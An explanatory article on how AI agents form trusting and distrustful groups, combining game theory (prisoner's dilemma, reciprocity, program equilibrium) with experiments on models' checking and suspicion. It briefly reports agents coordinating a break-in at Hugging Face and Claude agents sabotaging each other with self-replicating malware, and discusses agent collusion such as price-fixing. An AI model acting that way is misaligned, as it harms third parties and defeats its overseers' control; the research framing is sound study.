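# How AI agents divide into distrustful groups, and how trust forms among them

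## What does it mean for AI agents to split into distrustful groups?

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal over many steps, repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. Most current agents consist of a large language model (the kind of program behind today's chatbots) plus software that gives the model tools and a memory. Agents increasingly deal with each other. One company's purchasing agent may haggle with another company's sales agent, and a coding agent may start a dozen copies of itself and divide the work among them. In each case, an agent has to decide how much to rely on the others.

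A population of agents has split into distrustful groups when its members consistently rely freely on the same agents and treat the rest as suspect. The subject is no longer hypothetical. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents that had begun to call themselves a "swarm" coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

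### Agents, principals and trust

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The same model can run as thousands of agents at once for thousands of principals. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, counts each running copy as a separate agent because each has its own context and behaves as a distinct entity. Two copies of one model can therefore hold different information and work for rival firms.

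One agent trusts another when it leaves itself open to the other's failure or betrayal even though it could have checked or guarded against it. An agent that has no way to check is exposed to the same risk, but this doesn't count as trust. Trust in this sense is an act of the trusting agent and can be a mistake, so Reid and colleagues distinguish it from trustworthiness, the property of the other agent that would justify it.

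Researchers can measure trust when it is defined by conduct. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used a survival game in which four agents need a four-part password to escape, and each knows only its own part. An agent can pay one coin to work out a teammate's part itself. If it submits a wrong password it dies, and if nobody submits anything, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent that skips a check therefore risks its survival on the teammate. Some models check more than others whoever their teammates are, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself without memory of earlier games, and treated the drop in checking as a measure of trust. With a teammate that never erred, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 6.2 to 5.7. The samples are small (five runs per model with the reliable teammate) and the puzzles are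 simple arithmetic. Chen makes no claim about what goes on inside the models.

Asking agents how much they trust each other seems to be a poor way to measure their trust. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that explicit measures of trust between models do not reliably reveal their implicit trust in each other.

### When trusting pays

The basic rule of trust is older than language models. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* credits the sociologist James Coleman (1990) with the classic version, in which the decision to trust depends on the expected gain and the expected loss. Suppose that trusting brings an agent a gain G if the partner turns out reliable and a loss L if it does not, while staying away brings nothing. Write p for the chance that the partner is reliable. Trusting is then worth, on average,

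pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive when p(G + L) is greater than L, and so when

p > L / (G + L).

A purchasing agent, for example, could hand a batch of invoices to an outside agent. Good work would save the purchasing agent's principal $20, and bad work would cost $180 to fix. Trusting the outsider has a positive expected value only if the chance of good work is above 180 / (20 + 180), or 0.9. If the purchasing agent estimates that chance at 0.95, the expected gain is 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $180 = $10. At 0.85, the expected loss is $10.

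Under this rule, agents can split into groups without any hostility, because small differences in belief lead to large differences in behavior. An agent that rates its own group at 0.95 and everyone else at 0.85 will deal with every insider and no outsider, even though it expects outsiders to do good work 85% of the time.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If bad work costs only $20 to repair, the threshold drops to 0.5, and the agent that refused the outsider should now accept. Some agent infrastructure already works this way. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a blockchain protocol that adds a trust layer to existing standards for agent communication. Under the protocol, ratings from past clients are enough for low-stakes tasks, but high-stakes tasks call for stronger validation, such as cryptographic proofs or having parties with money at stake rerun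 the work.

Besides trusting a partner or staying away, an agent can usually deal with the partner and check its work. Suppose that in the invoice case a check costs $3 and always catches bad work before it does harm. At a reliability of 0.95, dealing and checking is worth $19 − $3 = $16, compared with $10 from trusting. Skipping the check is better only when the expected loss, (1 − p) × $180, is below $3, which requires p to be above about 0.983. When checks cost more, trusting is the best choice over a wider range of reliabilities. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, negotiating, contracting and verifying may cost more than the task is worth.

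### The prisoner's dilemma

In the invoice case, the partner's reliability is a fixed probability, but often the partner is also weighing its own payoffs. The standard model of that situation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Defecting means gaining at a cooperating partner's expense. In each cell below, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is the partner's.

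| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, and the same is true for the partner. Two players who reason this way therefore earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

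Confidence that the partner will cooperate does not make cooperating the better choice. If the partner cooperates with chance p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is larger for every p. If an agent could not exploit its partner and could only cooperate or walk away with 1, cooperating would gain it 2 or lose it 1 relative to walking away, so the trust rule would give a low threshold of 1/3. The chance to get 5 by defecting removes the reason to cooperate. In a single round between players who care only about these payoffs, cooperation therefore needs something else that changes the payoff from defecting. When the game repeats, it also matters that players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

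All of this concerns ideal players. Whether a given language model plays this way is a matter for experiment.

### Labels, trust clusters and how to measure a split

A label is a visible mark of membership, such as a team name, a developer or a model family. A trust cluster is a set of agents that trust each other and distrust the rest. The agents in a trust cluster are not necessarily the ones that share a label.

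An invented example with six agents illustrates the difference. A, B and C are labeled Blue, and D, E and F are labeled Green. Each number is the fraction of times the agent in the row accepted work from the agent in the column without checking it.

| | A (Blue) | B (Blue) | C (Blue) | D (Green) | E (Green) | F (Green) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Blue) | – | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
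| B (Blue) | 1.0 | – | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C (Blue) | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| D (Green) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| E (Green) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | – | 0.9 |
| F (Green) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | – |

The size of a split is the average trust inside groups minus the average trust across them. When the agents are grouped by colour, the 12 scores inside the groups average 0.47 and the 18 scores across them average 0.49. The difference is −0.02, so knowing the agents' colours is practically no help in predicting who trusts whom. If A, B and D form one group and C, E and F the other, the inside scores average 0.90 and the across scores average 0.20, a difference of 0.70. The population is deeply split, but no label identifies the two groups. Perhaps A, B and D once worked on the same project.

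Six agents can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and one of these will show the largest gap even if the scores are pure noise, so a researcher should choose the grouping beforehand or confirm it on new data. The gap also doesn't show the overall level of trust. Scores of 0.9 within groups and 0.7 between them give the same gap as scores of 0.2 and 0.0, though agents in the first population trust nearly everyone and those in the second trust almost no one.

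Agents that trust outsiders less than members of their own group aren't necessarily biased, since the outsiders may really do worse work. In the strict sense, in-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better, or believing them more, than outsiders who have behaved the same way. To detect it, an experimenter has to hold behaviour fixed and vary only the group label. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) did this by attributing the same kind of wrong answers to peers from different groups.

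Real agents have also shared a label without trusting each other. Anderson reports an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on one codebase with slightly different goals. Some had to convert it to one programming language, and others to a different one. All the agents had the same developer and model, but they tried to shut each other down and escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

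### Where the lines could fall

The Claude agents divided over what they had been told to do. Agents could also divide by developer, model family, principal, shared history or a meaningless label. An agent can learn much more from some of these divisions than from others.

An agent's developer and model family describe its origin. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another, which would give them some reason for trust. But Reid and colleagues warn that such agents share blind spots and make correlated errors, so a second opinion from a related agent is less valuable than it seems.

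A shared principal is probably a better reason for trust. When one organisation runs every agent, it can set their permissions and correct any of them. Reid and colleagues base their framework on what happens as this control shrinks. Inside one organisation, trust depends on knowing where an agent came from. When several organisations have agreed on common rules, somebody can vouch for the participants. On the open internet, no one can be counted on to vouch for them, so the framework makes distrust the default and requires every interaction to be contained and verified.

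Agents on different sides of any of these divisions can share a history. Two agents from different firms, for example, may have dealt honestly with each other for a long time. An arbitrary label, such as Blue or Green, gives no information about reliability, so if agents divide by it anyway, the cause must be something in the agents themselves.

### What trust can rest on

An agent can estimate a partner's reliability from experience, inspection or reputation. Experience is the record of its own dealings with the partner, which is what Chen's agents used. Its weakness is that a partner can build a good record in small matters and then cheat in a large one. Inspection means reading the partner's code, running it on test inputs, or verifying a proof of what it computed. Hammond and colleagues regard mutual transparency as an advantage of software agents over people, though in early 2025 they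 wrote that reading another agent's code to establish trust had yet to find practical applications. Reputation is what others know or believe about the partner's past conduct. It can inform an agent that has never met the partner, but it depends on a stable identity, because an agent that can return under a new name can escape a bad reputation.

*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a finer classification by Hu and Rong, with six categories: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Proof is a form of inspection, and reputation has the same name in both classifications. Stakes and constraints work differently, by changing the payoffs. A partner that forfeits a deposit when it cheats has a reason not to cheat, and a partner confined to a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) can do less damage. In the invoice case, a safeguard that cuts the possible loss from $180 to $20 lowers the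 threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, even though nobody has learned anything new about the partner. Such safeguards replace some trust with guarding, but they may be the easier place to start for two groups that distrust each other.

### Cooperation, coordination and collusion

Agents coordinate when they fit their actions together, as drivers do by keeping to the same side of the road. They cooperate when they act for a joint benefit, often at some risk or loss to themselves. They collude when their cooperation harms others or breaks the rules they were given. Hammond and colleagues similarly sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

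Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, where cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on conventions they describe as Indian, where cars yield to the left. The unspecialised models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The specialised models shared the goal of letting the ambulance through, and neither had any reason to distrust the other. Two groups of agents may therefore work badly together without distrusting each other, in which case reassurance would not help.

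Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome between agents with partly opposed goals where a different outcome would have helped at least one agent without hurting anyone. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, because both players get 1 when they could each have had 3. The outcome where one player gets 5 and the other gets 0 does not, because any change that helps the second player hurts the first. An outcome can therefore be unfair without counting as conflict. Language models can also end up with outcomes that are worse than necessary. Hammond and colleagues cite tests by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which agents shared a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute, and even the most advanced models of the time kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases.

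Collusion is the reverse problem, in which agents cooperate where somebody wanted them to compete. If the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are shops, "cooperate" can mean charging a high price and "defect" a low one. The payoffs and the reasoning are the same as before, but the outcome of 3 each is now a price-fixing cartel, and the payoffs don't count the effect on customers. Anything that helps two agents trust each other enough to escape mutual defection will also help the two shops fix prices.

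## How does trust grow between agents that deal with each other repeatedly?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by defecting, whatever its partner does. When the same two agents will meet again, the partner can retaliate in later rounds, and the defector may lose more than it gained. Game theorists call this mechanism direct reciprocity, and it sustains price-fixing cartels as readily as honest partnerships.

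### How repetition sustains cooperation

Suppose two agents play the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 repeatedly, with no fixed last round. Each multiplies the next round's payoff by a discount factor, δ, to compare it with this round's. δ can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. An agent that doesn't mind waiting, but sees a 10% chance that its partner will disappear before the next round, has a δ of 0.9.

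The harshest answer to a defection is permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting forever. Against such a partner, steady cooperation brings

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

Defecting now brings 5, and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, and so when

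δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting only 14. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the partnership fails.

Cooperation requires more patience when retaliation is milder. Under tit for tat, an agent copies its partner's last move, so the partner can defect once, accept one round of punishment and return to cooperation. This earns the partner 5 and then 0, while cooperating throughout earns 3 and then 3. Cooperating is better only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least about 0.67, compared with 0.5 under permanent retaliation. But tit for tat lets a partner make up for a mistake, which permanent retaliation never allows.

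Repetition also lowers the confidence an agent needs to cooperate. Suppose a new partner either uses permanent retaliation or always defects, and the discount factor is 0.9. Cooperating in the first round earns 30 points instead of 14 with a retaliating partner, a gain of 16, and loses a single point with one that always defects. By the trust rule p > L / (G + L), the agent should cooperate if it puts the probability that its partner retaliates above 1/17, or about 6%.

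Repeated dealings don't guarantee cooperation. Two agents that expect each other to defect will keep defecting, because neither gains by cooperating alone. And if both know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Agents that work together on a job with a fixed end may be in that position.

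### When agents can leave

Retaliation works only if the partner stays. In *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008) model a large population in which either partner can leave after any round. Both then get random new partners who know nothing about their past. The economists have in mind workers who shirk and quit, or borrowers who default and move to another city. For a software agent, leaving could be as easy as opening a new session under another name.

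If everyone in this population cooperates from the first round, an agent that defects and leaves earns 5 in every round, while the honest agents earn 3. However much it values future rewards, the agent gains by defecting, because it leaves before its partner can punish it. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that a population in which everyone starts by cooperating cannot be a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

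The remedy is to make the beginning of a partnership unattractive. Suppose every new partnership opens with one round that pays nothing, perhaps because the partners do a trial job that neither can profit from. Consider an agent in an established partnership with a discount factor of 0.9. If it stays honest, it earns 3 now and 3 in the next round, worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7. If it cheats and leaves, it earns 5 now and nothing in the next round, which is the opening round with its new partner. After that it can earn 3 a round either way, so it does better by staying honest. Cheating every new partner in turn is also worse than honesty. Measured from the start of a new partnership, that plan is worth about 23.7, compared with 27 for staying honest.

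This works only if the discount factor is at least 2/3 and the payoffs in the opening are low enough. In the model of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, partners defect on each other during the opening, which gives each of them 1 a round instead of 0. With these payoffs, a one-round opening is never enough, however patient the agents are. Two rounds are enough if the discount factor (in their model, the chance that both partners survive to the next round) is at least about 0.62. Longer openings lower this threshold towards 0.5, the figure for partners that cannot leave, but never below it.

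### Starting small

The weakness in this arrangement is that two strangers who both mean to stay honest would each gain by skipping the opening. If every pair did so, agents would again gain by cheating and leaving.

Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, model a population in which some players are myopic, meaning that they care only about the current round, and nobody can recognise them in advance. Partners therefore start with a testing phase and cooperate fully only if the test succeeds. The myopic players make cooperation possible because they make a patient partner hard to replace. An agent that cheats a patient partner has to find another, which takes an average of two tests if half of all strangers are myopic and ten if 90% are.

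A more patient population therefore doesn't necessarily cooperate more. In the working-paper version, Ghosh and Ray find that adding patient players affects cooperation very differently from making the already patient players more patient. This is likely because additional patient players make a lost partner easier to replace.

The partners can also choose how much to risk. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), two partners who are unsure of each other jointly set the stakes and raise them over time. Watson shows that a strong renegotiation condition selects such an arrangement, which addresses the concern that partners would abandon a slow start as soon as they had agreed on it. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds, in a related model, that good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

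The purchasing agent's batch of invoices shows why. Good work saves $20 and bad work costs $180, so trusting an outsider with a single batch requires 90% confidence. Suppose the outsider either always does good work or always does bad work, and the purchasing agent considers each equally likely. A trial on one-hundredth of a batch gains $0.20 or loses $1.80, for an average loss of $0.80. But half the time it reveals a partner whose next full batch will save $20, an expected saving of $10. The trial is therefore worthwhile at 50% confidence, and would be even at 10%.

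Raising the stakes gradually helps against a partner that passes the trial but plans to cheat later, because it limits what the partner can take at each step compared with the future business it would lose. The initial stakes should change with the cost of checking a partner or searching for another. In *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, Rauch and Watson (1999) link the tendency to start small to the riskiness of the project and the cost of finding another partner.

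Openings waste time that honest partners could have spent cooperating. According to *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, partners can shorten them by writing references for each other, even when nobody can verify the claims in them. Cooperation can also work when only some players start with an opening. In one numerical example by Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, about 88% of players cooperate immediately and the rest defect once before they cooperate. The risk of meeting one of the defectors is enough to make a good partner worth keeping. However, the example assumes that players have little temptation to defect, since they get 60 for defecting on a cooperator and 55 for mutual cooperation.

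### Insiders and outsiders without labels

An opening round with each new partner is enough to divide a population. At a discount factor of 0.9, an established partner who yields 3 a round is worth 30 to an agent, while an equally reliable stranger is worth 27 because the opening round yields nothing. The stranger would have to offer more than 3.33 a round after the opening to be worth switching to. The agent should therefore turn down outsiders who are up to 11% better than its current partner, even if it sees no group labels and doesn't believe outsiders are less honest.

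If three agents have completed their openings with each other, and three others have done the same among themselves, a table of who relies on whom will show two trust clusters. The clusters form because agents in different groups haven't had the opportunity to build a record with each other. This isn't favouritism in the strict sense, since each agent would treat an outsider with the same record the same way.

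When patient agents pair off, distrust of strangers becomes more justified. If 100 agents, half of them patient and half myopic, are paired at random, about 25 of the patient agents will meet another patient agent and settle down together. The other 75 agents go back to looking for partners, and only a third of them are patient. After another round of pairing, the share falls to about a quarter. No agent has changed, but a stranger is now less likely to be patient, so a longer opening period makes sense. That makes established partners even more valuable. *Long-Term Relationships as Safeguards* (Rob and Yang, 2005) shows that in a population that includes committed defectors, the freedom to stay with a good partner helps cooperation even though nobody has any information about outsiders. A longer opening period can also discourage a cheat from coming back under false identities.

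### Do language models learn to stop checking?

The theory assumes that agents remember their partners and take the future into account, but language-model agents may do neither. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) mentions a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures for this observation.

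Chen's survival game provides better evidence on memory. Three of the four agents run the model under test, and the fourth, D, is a script whose reliability Chen controls. The other agents can only infer that D gave a wrong answer, either because another agent's check produces a different result or because a teammate dies after submitting the password. None of the agents has a group label. Chen studied group labels separately in October 2026.

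For each model, Chen ran at least 50 games without memory, five series of games with memory in which D was always right, and ten series of 11 games for each pattern of D's failures. The table shows the average number of checks per game. The last column excludes the game in which D failed.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
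| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable teammate, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut it less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut it at all.

But agents with memory may check less because they learn that checks waste coins, not because they trust D. Chen replies that an agent that only wanted to save coins would do so whatever D's record, whereas these models check more when D has failed. The reply works well for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which after one failure checks as much as it does without memory. It works partly for Opus and GPT-5.1, which check more after a failure but still less than without memory. It doesn't work for Sonnet, which makes 2.20 checks when D has a perfect record,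 2.19 when D has failed, and 2.15 when D failed three times at the start.

Sonnet's choice of whom to check is more informative. Multiplying its checks by the share aimed at D gives about 1.25 checks on D per game without memory, 0.53 with memory and a perfect D, and 1.22 with memory when D fails twice at the start. In that last case, its checks on everyone else fall to 0.91, from about 4.05 without memory. A general effort to limit checking might explain why Sonnet checks less overall, but it can't explain why Sonnet still checks D almost as often as it does without memory. The number of checks on a particular partner is therefore a better sign of trust in that partner than the total.

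### Whom agents suspect after a failure

After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. The shares for Opus and Sonnet stayed at about 25%, as expected if an agent spreads its checks evenly over the four puzzles. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focus their checks on the agent that failed, while the two Claude models re-check the whole team.

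The contrast seems overdrawn. Gemini's 28% is also close to an even share, so D went from being almost exempt to receiving ordinary scrutiny. Sonnet didn't re-check anybody more after one failure, since its total stayed the same. When D failed in both of the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D, and Sonnet aimed 57%. The evidence for suspicion of a whole team comes mainly from Opus after a single failure. This behaviour could still matter a great deal for groups, because innocent teammates come under suspicion for one member's mistake. Chen compares it to collective punishment.

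The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. When D failed in games 1 and 5 instead of games 1 and 2, Opus aimed only 37% of its checks at D, and Sonnet only 24%. Suspicion also faded sooner, even though the second failure was more recent. Chen attributes this to the short written summary that agents carry from game to game, because two failures in a row are easier to sum up as "D is unreliable".

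A cluster of failures in games 4 and 5 had a less consistent effect. Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D over the whole series, less than with the spread-out failures, although that average includes three games before the first failure. In the last three games, it aimed 39% of its checks at D, compared with 55% when the failures came at the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead remained more suspicious of a teammate that had first built up a good record than of one that failed at the start. With only ten series per pattern, these differences between models are at most suggestive.

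Heavy checking did not keep agents alive. In the series with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks a game and survived 44% of the time, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks and survived 84% of the time. However, the game's rules penalize hesitation, and D gains nothing by being wrong. Chen's results are about relying on a teammate's competence, so they can't show how agents treat a partner that profits from betraying them.

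### Is less checking better?

An agent should run a check only if the result could change what it does next. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios around this idea. In each one, a model makes three decisions about relying on, checking or helping imperfect partners. The scenario states all the costs and probabilities, so they could calculate the best choice at every step.

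Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62%, and Qwen3.8 27B in 57%. In 32 scenarios the best first move was to check nobody, yet Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary checks across all models, 61 would have been useless even if free. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a check that reduced the expected loss by 0.046.

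The models that bought too many checks could still miss cheaper ways to learn about a partner. In 15 scenarios, the best first move was to accept a slightly higher cost to see how a partner performed, much as an agent does when it starts small. Sol did so in all 15, Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. In seven pairs of matching scenarios, Sonnet 5 bought the useful audit whenever one was available, but never divided the work in the way that would have taught it the same thing.

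Chu and Huang conclude that how often an agent checks is a poor proxy for well-calibrated trust. Chen's comparison of a model with its memoryless version therefore can't show whether either checked the right amount. However, Chu and Huang gave their models the partners' failure rates in the instructions, whereas Chen's models had to infer that something was wrong.

### Learning who lies, and listening to a lone witness

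Anthropic tested whether models notice a liar that nobody has warned them about. The model plays a listener that makes 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts report overlapping parts of the truth, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. Because the reports overlap, a lie will eventually contradict an honest scout's report, and the listener can identify the liar when one scout contradicts two others.

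Newer Claude models did better. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept its accuracy in the routing task near 85%, while the Sonnet models dropped to 62%. The liar in this test never adapted, though, and one that did would probably be harder to catch.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a partner who is right. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the better one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 reached a majority for the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. Four agents voting at random would do so 31% of the time, so for most models, voting after a discussion was about as accurate as voting at random, or less accurate.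 Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly every time.

The score doesn't distinguish groups whose members kept a decisive fact to themselves from groups that heard the fact and ignored it, and only ignoring it is a failure of trust. Anthropic also points out that general scepticism can't solve both problems. It would protect the listener from the lying scout but make a group even less willing to believe its only informed member.

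### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

An agent can correctly identify an untrustworthy partner and still gain nothing from knowing this. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects one after another. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly aimed to make every negotiation fail. Each project had a deal acceptable to all four honest agents, so they could always have outvoted the saboteur. Each agent carried only its trust scores for the others from one project to the next.

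In the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth project. But scores alone never significantly increased the number of agreements. Agents also needed instructions on how to use them. In a setting with fewer hard bargainers, Grok 4.1 Fast agents agreed on 45.5% of projects without scores and on 68.5% with scores and instructions. Instructions helped much less when the scores were meaningless. Agents then agreed on 49% of projects when every score was 0.5 and on 55.5% when the scores were random.

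To test whether the instructions helped only by improving the scores, Sarker and colleagues gave instructed Grok agents the scores that uninstructed ones had formed. In the same setting, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had calculated the scores. The uninstructed agents had therefore already had enough information to agree more often. Some had rejected acceptable deals from partners they trusted, hoping for better terms, and their votes together with the saboteur's had blocked those deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less from the instructions, although its scores were often more accurate. Both are small, fast models, and stronger ones may need less help.

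Trust can also grow without any good conduct. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, two copies of a model exchanged three turns of small talk before one tried to change the other's mind on a disputed question. The small talk raised the rate at which models changed their answers by 15 to 18 percentage points on average across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all now old models, even though the arguments were the same with and without it. Telling a model only that its partner was another AI raised persuasion by about 1 point, while describing a relationship, such as a long collaboration, raised it by 10 to 20. But in an investment game with $1,000 at stake, most versions of the same small talk slightly reduced the amount that models entrusted to their partner.

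## Can agents trust each other by reading each other's code or being copies?

Two agents that meet only once can't build a record of honest dealing. But software agents, unlike people, can read each other's programs before they act. If they can be sure of what they read, this is enough to sustain cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Copies of the same program might not even need to read anything, since each can expect the other to choose as it does.

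### A program that cooperates only with its copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game so that each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's text before it picks a move. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who pointed out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma needs only one rule:

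If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player that switched earns at most 1. Neither player gains by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

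In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better because the partner's move stays the same whatever the agent does. Here, changing a program so that it defects against its copy makes it a different program, and the partner responds to that difference before choosing its move. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits the first programs of this kind to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988).

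Stable outcomes can be unfair. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. An outcome where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time can therefore be stable, even though they average 1.5 and 4. Mutual defection is also stable, because neither player can earn more than 1 against a program that always defects.

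### How one comment splits a population

The copy-only program compares texts, so it treats a friendly program with a typing difference the same way as a hostile one. In an example from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two copies defect on each other if only one of them has an added comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), Oesterheld adds that an extra space would do the same. So would writing the rule in reverse, as "if the programs differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate".

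If 100 agents all run the copy-only program, 50 with the comment and 50 without, each agent cooperates with its own version and defects on the other. The cooperation rate is 1 within groups and 0 between them. If every agent plays every other once, each earns about 2.0 a game, instead of the 3 it would earn if they all cooperated. With ten versions, each run by ten agents, the average falls to about 1.2.

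All the agents in this population are equally honest. Each is right to expect the other group to defect, but only because that group follows the same rule. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call the program CliqueBot and compare a world of such agents to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

The groups can merge if principals are free to copy each other's code. With groups of 60 and 40, an agent in the smaller group would raise its average payoff from about 1.8 to 2.2 by adopting the larger group's code. Developers could also give each program a list of approved partners. But as Barasz and colleagues object, someone then has to decide in advance which programs will cooperate, and the programs can't judge a newcomer for themselves.

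Programming contests have produced similar behaviour. Filan entered one in which contestants could each submit up to three short JavaScript programs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Many programs searched the opponent's code for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan realised afterwards that a better plan would have been to enter two helpers that cooperated with his main program and defected against everyone else's. Oesterheld recalls an earlier contest, from about 2014, in which the winning program contained this kind of string but defected anyway. Anyone can paste such a string into a program, so it works as a label but doesn't guarantee what the program will do.

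### Cooperation by proof

To get past the comment problem, a program has to judge its opponent by what it does rather than by how its code is written. It could run the opponent's program to find out, but if both programs try this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the loop with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes explicit the main assumption, which is that the proof system proves only true statements. Under that assumption, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects on it, so no opponent can exploit it.

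The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets FairBot. Mutual cooperation fits the programs' definition, but mutual defection seems to fit it equally well. In the earlier paper *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) looked for outcomes that are consistent with the programs' definitions, but Barasz and colleagues point out that many games have several such outcomes or none.

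Löb's theorem, a result from logic, settles the question. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A proof system can't meet this condition for every statement, only for those it can prove anyway.

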